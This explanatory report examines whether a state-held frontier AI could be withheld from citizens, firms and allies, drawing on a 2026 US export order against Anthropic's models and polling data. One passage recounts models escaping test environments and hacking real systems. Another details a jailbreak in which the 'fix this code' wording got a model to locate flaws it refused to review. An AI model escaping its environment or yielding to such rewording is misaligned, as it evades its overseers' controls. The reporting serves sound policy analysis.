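# Demands to release a state-held frontier AI to citizens, industry and allies

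## What a state-held frontier AI is, and why some think a state could hold it back

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 private companies build nearly all of them, mostly in the United States and China, and make their money by selling access. Since 2024 several writers and officials have proposed that a government should build such a model itself or take over one that a company has built. A state-held frontier AI is a frontier model whose weights and terms of use a government controls, whoever built it. One reason people give for wanting one is safety. A government does not depend on income from selling AI, so it could withhold a dangerous model that a company would feel bound to sell. It is unclear whether a government could keep refusing once domestic firms, voters, allied governments and its own agencies all asked for the model.

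### Models, weights and access

A frontier model is a very large mathematical function that takes in and produces text, images or computer code. Its builder starts with billions of adjustable numbers set at random, runs an enormous amount of text through the function on thousands of specialised chips, and changes the numbers slightly after each batch so that the function gets better at predicting the text. Developers call this first and longest stage pretraining. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. The result is a file of learned numbers, called the weights, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to produce but fits on a few hard drives. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without anyone's permission, and can often remove the refusals with modest further training.

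Most users do not have the weights. They have hosted access: they send requests over a network to machines the owner controls and get answers back. The owner can read the requests, charge for them, close an account or switch the model off. It can also run classifiers, smaller programs that screen requests and answers for misuse such as help with hacking. An owner that publishes open weights gives up all of these controls, because copies end up on machines it cannot reach and nobody can recall them.

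### The ladder of release

Release is any step that lets a new group of people use a model, so a government can release a model without giving the public access.

| Rung | Who can use the model | Who has the weights | Can the owner reverse the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders only | The staff who train and test it | The owner | Yes |
| Government agencies | Officials, soldiers, intelligence analysts, contractors | The owner, plus any closed government network that runs its own copy | Yes, while the copies stay inside government |
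| Trusted partners and allies | Firms, laboratories and foreign governments the owner approves | The owner, unless a partner gets a copy | Yes for hosted access; hardly for a copy |
| Restricted public version | Anyone, with some abilities blocked | The owner | Yes |
| Full public access | Anyone, with those abilities unblocked | The owner | Yes, though users will by then have built work around it |
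| Open weights | Anyone, anywhere | Everyone who downloads the file | No |

The levels of access are ordered by how many people get in, which is only roughly the order of risk. Giving the weights to one careless ally could do more damage than giving a hundred million people a restricted version. A thief who copies the weights from the builders' servers gets what an open release would have given him, whatever level of access the state has chosen.

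Keeping a model at the lowest levels of release also does less for safety than the word "withholding" suggests, because the model may still do things nobody authorised during internal deployment. Internal deployment is use inside the organisation that holds the model, which for a government includes its contractors. Derek B. Johnson recalled, in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), a summer in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped internal test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. No outside customer was involved. A state that withheld a model from the public but let its own agencies use it would address misuse by outsiders, but not unauthorised actions by the model itself.

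### Proposals for a government project

The best-known official proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. In its November 2024 annual report, the Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, which it defined as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. The executive branch would get authority to sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Secretary of Defense would give the effort the highest priority rating in defence procurement. The recommendation did not cover who might use the finished system.

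In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner both predicted and advocated a government AI project. He expected some form of it by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could protect the weights from Chinese spies or be trusted with such a powerful weapon. He expected the companies to work with the government much as defence contractors work with the Pentagon, and the core researchers to move to a secure site. But he wanted the United States to offer the technology's peaceful benefits to a wide group of countries if they stayed out of the race.

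In a December 2024 analysis, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued tentatively against a single Western AI project. Merging the Western developers would end the race among them, but it might well intensify the race with China. A single project could spend more on security but would also be a more tempting target. Concentration of power was the deciding factor for them, because one project would leave a small group in control of the technology with no domestic rival.

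The proposals for these designs do not discuss at length how they would affect release. A sole project is in the best position to refuse release because it has no domestic competitor that might ship first. It is also the sole supplier, so everyone who wants the technology has to bring the demand to the same few officials.

### The argument that a state could withhold

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

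1. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, and a company has to get the money back from customers, or from investors who expect customers.
2. A company that sits on a finished model loses those customers to rivals who sell theirs.
3. So companies feel pressure to release models before they have made them safe.
4. A government pays with taxes and needs no customers.
5. So a government can keep a dangerous model on a low rung for as long as the danger lasts.

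People who agree on little else accept the steps of the argument that concern companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, conceded them in September when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and make the risks more acute. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), an otherwise hostile reply, quoted that line with approval and blamed the worst prospects on a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' cash. Amodei went further in a second essay in November, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", a remark the blogger thezvi picked out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

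The pressure has limits, however, and Anthropic's own conduct in late 2026 shows some of them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had delayed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January, partly to protect the weights better. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one model. Investors did not obviously object. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after it raised $81 billion in the largest public share offering on record. One day's trading is weak evidence, and the shares may have risen for other reasons.

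In November, Amodei (2026) described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* "market-like forces" that reward caution. Recruits choose the company with the better safety practice, and the companies they turned down hear about it and copy the practice. He still called the race to the bottom "very real". He also called six weeks a very substantial delay, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That remark is probably the best support for the argument that a state could hold a frontier AI back, which would take years of waiting when a company can wait only for weeks.

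Whether a government could do that depends on the last two steps, and both are weaker than they look. A government project of the kind the Commission described would rely on contracts with companies that make their money selling AI, and those companies would want commercial rights to what they had helped to build. Taxpayers might want a return too, especially if the largest training clusters cost more than a trillion dollars by about 2030, as Aschenbrenner expected. A government would also be competing with other countries. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman separated a commercial view of AI from a national one, in which countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Taking the model off the market removes the commercial motive but leaves the national one, which may well grow stronger. The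 national motive favours building fast and using AI widely inside government, but not necessarily selling it to the public.

### The argument that a state could not

Those who disagree accept that a state has no customers but point out that it has constituents. Voters can remove the people who decide. Domestic firms employ those voters, pay taxes and lobby. Allied governments host bases and share intelligence, and they can start programmes of their own. Government agencies have budgets, missions and supporters in the legislature. None of these groups pays for the model directly, so the state loses no revenue by refusing them, but it puts at risk other things officials care about, such as votes and allied cooperation.

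When a company refuses to sell, its customers turn to a competitor, and the company may hear little more about it. When a government holds the only model of its kind, people who want it can only press the government or build their own. The European Union was talking about building its own by the end of 2026. Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026) reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a summit in Paris on 2 December that the United States and China had spent the past year restricting access to advanced technologies and that Europe had to invest where its dependence was riskiest. No state-held frontier AI existed then, and she was responding to restrictions on technology in private hands.

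Still, not all public pressure need favour release. CyberScoop described the American midterm elections of November 2026 as defined in part by a broad voter backlash against AI, data centres and Silicon Valley's influence on policy. A government that answered to those voters might find it easy to refuse release, at least until the withheld model could do something they badly wanted. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether a state faces demands than about which demands favour release, and whether together they exert more pressure than the market does. Aschenbrenner and the Commission gave little attention to that comparison.

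### The nationalisation dispute of 2026

Calls for state control grew in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced that it considered its new model, Claude Mythos, too powerful for immediate public release. This is a little awkward for the argument above, because a company's decision to withhold a model helped revive the case for taking control of such models away from companies.

Spencer Ackerman, a longtime national security journalist, supported nationalisation. Adam Thierer argued against it in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. He rejected both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright government ownership, and "soft" nationalisation, in which the state takes shares or a cut of the profits. Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed that the public own half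 of the large AI companies. According to Thierer, supporters of state control always claim that a powerful technology needs central management for the sake of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth.

His main objection is economic. Firms find out which ideas work by trying them in the market, but if the government held a stake in AI, officials would choose which firms deserve support and which technical approaches go ahead. He also sees a threat to free speech. Where a remedy is needed, he prefers broad taxes or regulations that apply to everyone.

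Thierer fears officials who decide what gets built and who benefits. Supporters of a government project make a safety argument that depends on officials having that power and using it well. Thierer's warning gives no reason to think that they would release too much. If anything, it suggests that politics would shape the choice, so that a well-connected industry might get access while others waited. Karpf's reply to Amodei shows that one can distrust the companies without wanting the state to own them. He argued that the industry should not set the pace, and looked to regulation to change what the market rewards.

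### How things stand in December 2026

No government has announced that it holds its own frontier model. One could exist in secret, but building it would take chips, electricity and researchers in quantities that are hard to hide.

Governments have funded smaller models, and the best-known ones were released openly from the start. The Technology Innovation Institute, which the government of Abu Dhabi funds, published the weights of its Falcon models from 2023 onwards. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus in 2025, with its training data and code. Neither was a frontier model, and nobody had a strong safety reason to hold either back, so they are weak evidence of what a state would do with a dangerous one. They do suggest that a public builder with nothing to sell may be quite eager to publish.

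The United States government is mostly a customer of frontier AI developers. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote in February that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks and in the national laboratories. Some agencies can also hold weights themselves. Accenture Federal Services (2026) announced in December that it would bring open-weight models from the developer Reflection to agencies' own systems, including one for a national security customer on a network with no outside connection. The source is a vendor's press release. Others can download the same models, so the agency would control only its own copy.

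Washington came closer to controlling frontier AI in June, when it used an export order to restrict Anthropic's Mythos-class models. Fortune (2026) reported that an administration official told Axios that any future model crossing the same capability threshold would have to go through the government before release, though this remark does not have the force of a rule.

The institutions that followed are mostly advisory or voluntary. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for advanced AI). It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force. Its other members include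 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump told it to keep America in the lead as well as protect Americans' interests.

The Force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the Force had commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and what it called model control and accountability. The Force is also building a system for developers to report breaches and other incidents. Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting.

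On 3 December officials met the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) to set dates, which CNA (2026) listed from a White House statement. By 31 December each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor model safety. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by the same day the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. None of these commitments gives the government a say over whether a model goes on sale.

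Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to block dangerous AI. In June he called for mandatory testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay listed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a general pacing of the frontier. WPXI quotes him as favouring "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" to slow development unless safety and security improve to match. He suggested that a federal standards centre could decide when a pause is warranted, if Congress gave it the power, CyberScoop reported.

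This would let the state keep a model off the market without holding the weights, paying for the training or running the model itself, all of which a government project would involve. Companies would still want to sell, so the commercial pressure in the argument's opening steps would remain, but it would fall on the officials who could approve a release. Amodei described his proposal as "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", and Congress had not enacted it as of early December.

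## Domestic firms and expert users: the export order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreigners from its two newest models, which in practice made them unavailable to everyone. Security experts, the company and some members of Congress objected, and the department withdrew the order after eighteen days. No government has come closer to withholding a frontier model from people who were asking for it. The case fits a state-held model only in part, because the models belonged to a company and were already on sale, but it is still the best record of how quickly domestic demand can build and what it can achieve.

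### From launch to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post from the end of the month. Fable 5 had classifiers to stop it from helping with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer blocks, and only the trusted partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing could use it, to find and patch software vulnerabilities before attackers could exploit them.

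A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that nobody objected. Another person close to the company said in a Reuters story, The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), that the government had approved the release. An executive order of 2 June had just set up a voluntary scheme for vetting frontier models before they go public. Several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* described Fable as that order's first test case and said Anthropic knew it.

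Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models through its cloud business, were meanwhile testing Fable 5. They found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security and a former government adviser on cybersecurity, to review their report, and Kahn (2026) summarised her findings in *'Fix this code'*. The researchers gave Fable code with known flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues but wrote patches when asked to "fix this code", and the researchers turned its output by hand into scripts for testing the patches. A model has to find a flaw before it can patch it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for flaws.

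On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, brought up the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models worried him. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported.

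Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m., by the company's account, they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before Anthropic sent either model abroad or gave it to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lawyers dispute whether the rules cover a model that customers only use over a network. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for all users, including Americans, and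 left its older models running.

### Talks and terms, 13 to 30 June

Anthropic's senior technical staff flew to Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had ended with the order still in place, according to Herrera and Nolan. Press accounts said officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security researchers think no developer can currently build. On Thursday 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal, including a joint way of judging which future jailbreaks were serious.

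The government made its first concession on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of organisations in the United States, over 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick wrote on X that his officials had evaluated the diversion risks "now presented" by the models and that exporting them no longer required a licence, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

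In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, and to cooperate with the government, according to DW's report on a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw. Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific. When a new model materially advances the frontier in an area that matters to national security, the company will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards so they can test both before broad release. It will also report significant jailbreaks to officials, show them its threat intelligence before publishing it, set aside staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint work, and help write a voluntary industry standard.

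Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding and debugging requests. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model that, in Anthropic's own tests, could find the same flaws that Fable had found in the Amazon report. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards step in, users could still get the blocked behaviour from the older model.

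Mythos 5 stayed restricted, and at the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating to extend access to its other Glasswing partners, domestic and foreign. Fable 5 continued to refuse a good deal of legitimate security work, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block ambiguous requests, such as finding vulnerabilities, as well as some probably harmless ones as a safety margin.

### Who asked for the models back

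Security professionals were the first to organise. On Sunday 14 June, less than two days after the shutdown, Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, led an open letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. An early report, Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* (2026), counted 30-odd signers, and the Associated Press text in NDTV's *Cyber Leaders Urge Trump Administration To Ease Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* gave more than 100. The signers included academics and employees of companies such as Nvidia, Adobe, Zoom and Google.

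The signers wrote that taking the strongest tools from defenders without a good reason was dangerous, because attackers were already using AI and China's models were only months behind the best American ones. They also asked for an open, scientific process for judging AI risks in future. They believed the jailbreak had only enabled secure code review, and SC Media reported that they did not think officials should treat that as an offensive capability. Moussouris, who signed, argued that defenders need to ask a model to fix bugs, explain the fix and write tests for it, and she called this the most valuable thing AI can do for defensive security. She concluded that nobody could meaningfully repair the supposed flaw, and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders.

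That argument is difficult for any government that holds such a model, because the people best placed to say that withholding is pointless are also the people who most want the tool. Officials may also discount them for reasons unrelated to their expertise or their interest. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and that asking her to review the report may have inflamed matters.

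In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, posted on the night of the order, Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product that hundreds of millions of people use, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. It objected to the lack of a transparent process set out in statute, not to the government blocking a model.

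Customers appear less often in the reporting than one might expect, and mostly in the company's own appeals, where it apologised to them and said how many there were. Herrera and Nolan found one Amazon engineer who said some colleagues were sorry they had never tried Fable. Three days may have been too short for businesses to build anything on the model that they would miss.

The first reaction in Congress was cautious. CyberScoop reported that some members criticised the order and others wanted more information. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, Sam Liccardo, Ted Lieu, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, wrote to Lutnick. They asked about his legal authority, the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for restoring access, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026).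 The last of their twelve questions was whether other developers had received such letters and whether the department would make a general rule, with public comment, before applying the control more widely (Liccardo, Obernolte and colleagues, 2026). They wanted an answer by 26 June. The department could meet these demands for reasons and procedure without releasing anything.

Domestic firms did not all lobby for the same outcome. Amazon and at least five other companies had called officials to warn them about Fable, and those calls triggered the shutdown. Amazon stood to lose money from the shutdown because it was an investor and sold the model. A government that held its own model would probably hear from firms on both sides, and a firm without access might warn that the model was too dangerous for its competitors to have.

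Not every expert wanted the models back. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote that Anthropic had described its product as a munition so often that a government had believed it. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had served briefly in the Trump administration, thought the order absurd but speculated that people who fear catastrophe from AI, perhaps including some Anthropic staff, might welcome anything that slowed development. Kahn (2026) reported both reactions in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

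### Whether the order contained anything

The campaign's main factual claim was that the order had not kept any capability out of reach, because anyone could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic tested this on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify them too. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted its product back on the market. But it named the models, three of them from competitors, and the open letter's signers reported similar experience from their daily work.

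Officials mostly expressed concern about the model underneath Fable and who might gain access to it. One told Axios that the administration did not see other models as threats to national security because none passed the bar that Mythos had set. According to Reuters, Lutnick's letter cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg reported that the letter gave no basis for the restrictions beyond citing laws on that kind of diversion. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having already used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never mentioned Chinese access in the talks about the order.

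The claim therefore holds for the technique but fails, or is at least unproven, for the model. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. That is hard to reconcile with the letter's statement that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at it. Kahn noted that Mythos was also the first model to complete both simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. A jailbreak that gave the public all of these abilities would have mattered a great deal, but nobody had found one. Testers from the government, the institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours on Fable before the launch without finding what Anthropic calls a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once. Anthropic also wrote that someone would probably find one eventually.

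Officials also complained about the company's conduct. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that Amodei had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it. IAPP relayed a senior official's comment to Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". If that is right, the order was partly meant to make the company cooperate. A government that held the model itself would have had neither this reason to act nor this means of pressure.

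### How long a hold is worth anything

Suppose a government holds back a model for T months, and someone outside its control offers a comparable one L months after the held model would have come out. The hold then delays access for people who would misuse the ability by the shorter of the two periods, or min(T, L).

| Lag before a comparable model appears (L) | Length of the hold (T) | Exposure averted |
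|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0.6 months (the 18 days of June 2026) | None |
| 4 months | 0.6 months | 0.6 months |
| 4 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |

The first row reflects the campaigners' claim that weaker models could already match the Amazon technique. The second and third rows use a May 2026 estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, that open models trail the frontier by about four months. Open models are the right comparison because a government can restrict its own companies but cannot recall weights that a foreign developer has published. On that estimate, a state that held a model back for a year would be ahead of open models for about four months. For the other eight, it would be refusing its own citizens a capability that foreigners could download.

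The demands for release would therefore grow stronger just as the hold stopped being useful. In the first months, a government can say that the ability exists nowhere else. Once an open model matches it, the government can no longer say this, and every firm that asked earlier can point to competitors abroad who have the ability. A government that planned for this might promise release as soon as a match appeared. It would then have to resist demands for about as long as L, which is months, rather than the years a permanent monopoly would require, and it would have to do so again with each new model.

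Four months is an average, but officials would be deciding about a particular ability. The lag for finding simple flaws in code was zero. It could be much longer for chaining many flaws into a complete attack without human help, the ability that set Mythos apart, because a developer can do well on general tests without having trained for that skill. The lag can also be shorter for some adversaries than for others. The letter's signers thought China's government probably has models it has not made public. If so, a hold would keep Mythos-level hacking ability from criminals for longer than from China, the state that worried Lutnick most.

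Withholding the model also affects the lag, L. Rivals can copy part of a model's ability by training their own on its answers, which is called distillation, and Albergotti listed this among the dangers of Chinese access to Mythos. Cutting off access slows the copying and so lengthens L. But a long refusal may also persuade other countries to spend more on their own models, which would shorten L.

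A delay of this kind helps most if defenders use it. Project Glasswing was designed to let selected firms patch their software before the ability spread. The order of 12 June might have given those firms more time, but it also cut them off from Mythos 5 along with everyone else, which stopped the patching for two weeks. The exemption of 26 June corrected that, at least for the American partners on the list.

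### A company's model, already on sale

Pressure to release a state-held model would probably be weaker at first than it was in the June case. Fable had been on sale for three days, and Anthropic had users to cut off, a launch to defend and a stock market listing in preparation. People generally protest more at losing something than at never having been offered it. A government that had never released its model would have no customers to cut off, and there would be no company with engineers and a press office to argue for release. Without access to the state's model, outsiders could not easily show that rival models were as good.

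But demand also came from people who had never had the model. After Anthropic showed Mythos to its first dozen partners in April, foreign governments and businesses clamoured for it, Herrera and Nolan wrote, and the list of approved users grew several times over before June. The news that the model existed and could find old flaws that experts had missed set off this demand. A government project could try to keep its model's existence secret, but that would be hard once several agencies were using it, and a government that wanted credit for the money it had spent might not want secrecy.

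The two cases also differ legally. Anthropic could dispute the department's authority over its product, and the House members could ask about a published statute. A firm refused access to a government's own model would have much weaker legal grounds for a challenge. It would need to persuade officials or Congress, which is slower, but the government could not blame anyone else for the refusal.

### Who got their way

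One reading is that the government gave way to pressure. It ordered a shutdown, faced heavy objections within two days and lifted the order within three weeks, without obtaining the unbreakable guardrails that officials had reportedly demanded. Bove wrote that lifting the order effectively put the market back where it had been before. The government got one new classifier and a set of promises, much of which, by Anthropic's own account, continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation. The episode can reasonably be cited as evidence that states give way to domestic demand.

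The other reading is that the state kept the power to decide and showed it would use that power. Before June no administration had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Afterwards Anthropic was showing its most powerful models to government testers before release and waiting for approval to add partners to Mythos 5. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", since no company would now risk defying the White House. The government's power also put pressure on Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove pointed out that investors would worry about a product that officials could switch off at will.

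The second reading seems somewhat closer to the evidence, though the case does not settle the question. The open letter's signers had argued that asking a model to fix code was not an attack, but the settlement blocked the technique anyway. The reporting covers the negotiations with the company at length, but does not show that the letter or the questions from the House changed officials' minds. Outside pressure may have shaped the order of release, since the first users to regain access to Mythos 5 were American organisations that could claim a defensive purpose.

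The department also conceded little about procedure. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agency had formally reviewed the order and that the law had not required such a review.

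## Voters: caution in polls, and demand for medical and economic benefits

The open letter for Fable and Mythos in June had more than a hundred signatories. A government that held its own model would also face the rest of the electorate. Throughout 2025 and 2026, American voters told pollsters that they wanted AI developed more slowly and under firmer control. Officials could take those polls as support for withholding the model, but the pollsters did not ask voters what they would give up for slower development and firmer control. Someone who favours caution in general may still push hard for a particular benefit, such as a treatment for his own illness.

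### What pollsters asked

Reports on AI polling often fail to distinguish between whether respondents want AI to develop more slowly, whether they think the government should be able to block a model, and whether they would go without a useful tool or a cure to let the government block one.

Pollsters most often asked about the speed of AI development. The largest survey on this, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), had 5,119 adult respondents. The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked much the same question in the autumn, and the Los Angeles Times reported the results in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technological rivalry, explicitly asked respondents to trade off safety rules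 against speed. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, the choice was between caution and the race with China.

The most clearly worded poll questions about the power to block a model are in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), from the commercial polling firm Verasight, and *AI Toplines* (2026), from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI). AIPI campaigns for AI regulation, so its wording deserves more suspicion, though many of its questions gave an argument for each side.

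| Poll | Sample | Choice put to respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 adults | AI is advancing too quickly, at about the right pace, or too slowly | 63%, 19%, 2% |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | US adults | AI is developing too fast, about right, or too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | 80%, 9% |
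| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage the risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80%, 20% |
| Verasight, 18–19 June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Support or oppose federal authority to block the release of an AI system "found to pose a risk" | 80% support |
| AIPI, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Government safety review before release as a requirement, or as a company's choice | 65%, 22% |

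Poll answers about the speed of AI development hardly changed during 2026, and they cross party lines. YouGov (2026) found at the end of May that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly. But people who say this may want anything from slightly slower product launches to a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reported a mid-September YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the country had to develop it faster than China, and respondents also expected it to bring medical and scientific breakthroughs. An official could cite that survey to support either withholding a model or releasing it quickly.

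Poll results depend heavily on the alternative offered. AIPI asked the same voters twice about a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety measures to the ban by 66% to 21%. Most of these voters wanted some control and chose the milder kind when it was offered. For the same reason, they would probably prefer a restricted version of a withheld model to no release.

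Support for letting the government block a model is broad, but many supporters know little about the disputes involved. In a Verasight survey run a week into the shutdown of Fable, 49% of respondents wanted the government to have the final say in a dispute over safety, 16% wanted the companies to have it, and 35% were not sure. Asked whom they trusted more to judge whether the model was safe, 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

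Verasight's question about blocking also presupposes that someone has found a risk. A government with its own model would have to identify the risk itself, and voters might not believe it. *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in Pew's February survey 67% did not trust the government to regulate AI, while 59% distrusted the companies.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before anyone can control it. Its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Most respondents did not support developing human-level AI until someone could prove it safe and controllable. Three-quarters wanted strong regulation, and they preferred oversight like that of medicines to self-regulation.

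None of these pollsters seems to have asked whether people would give up a tool or a cure. Gallup's question mentioned slower AI development as a downside of caution, but not a loss to anyone in particular. AIPI asked whether it mattered more in AI policy to keep powerful AI from America's enemies or to give developers "the freedom to innovate and bring benefits of AI to the public". Voters preferred keeping it from enemies by 71% to 17%, but AIPI had combined the public benefits with freedom for developers and hadn't asked voters to imagine losing anything themselves. A harder test would describe a model that could speed up the search for a treatment a relative needs but could also help someone build a weapon, and then ask whether the government should withhold it for two years. Support for caution might be lower than 80% with that wording.

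### Using AI, and losing it

People who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast also use it heavily. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Pew found that about half of American adults used chatbots by February. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 51% had used AI to research topics they were curious about and 20% to get medical advice. An October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, helps explain why people use AI despite their concerns. In that poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% called it good for them personally and 49% called it bad for them.

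Heavy use means that a government could not easily take away AI that people already have, but it is not a demand for the strongest model. Most of those 1.2 billion people are probably content with whatever their app gives them, and would not know that a government had a better model.

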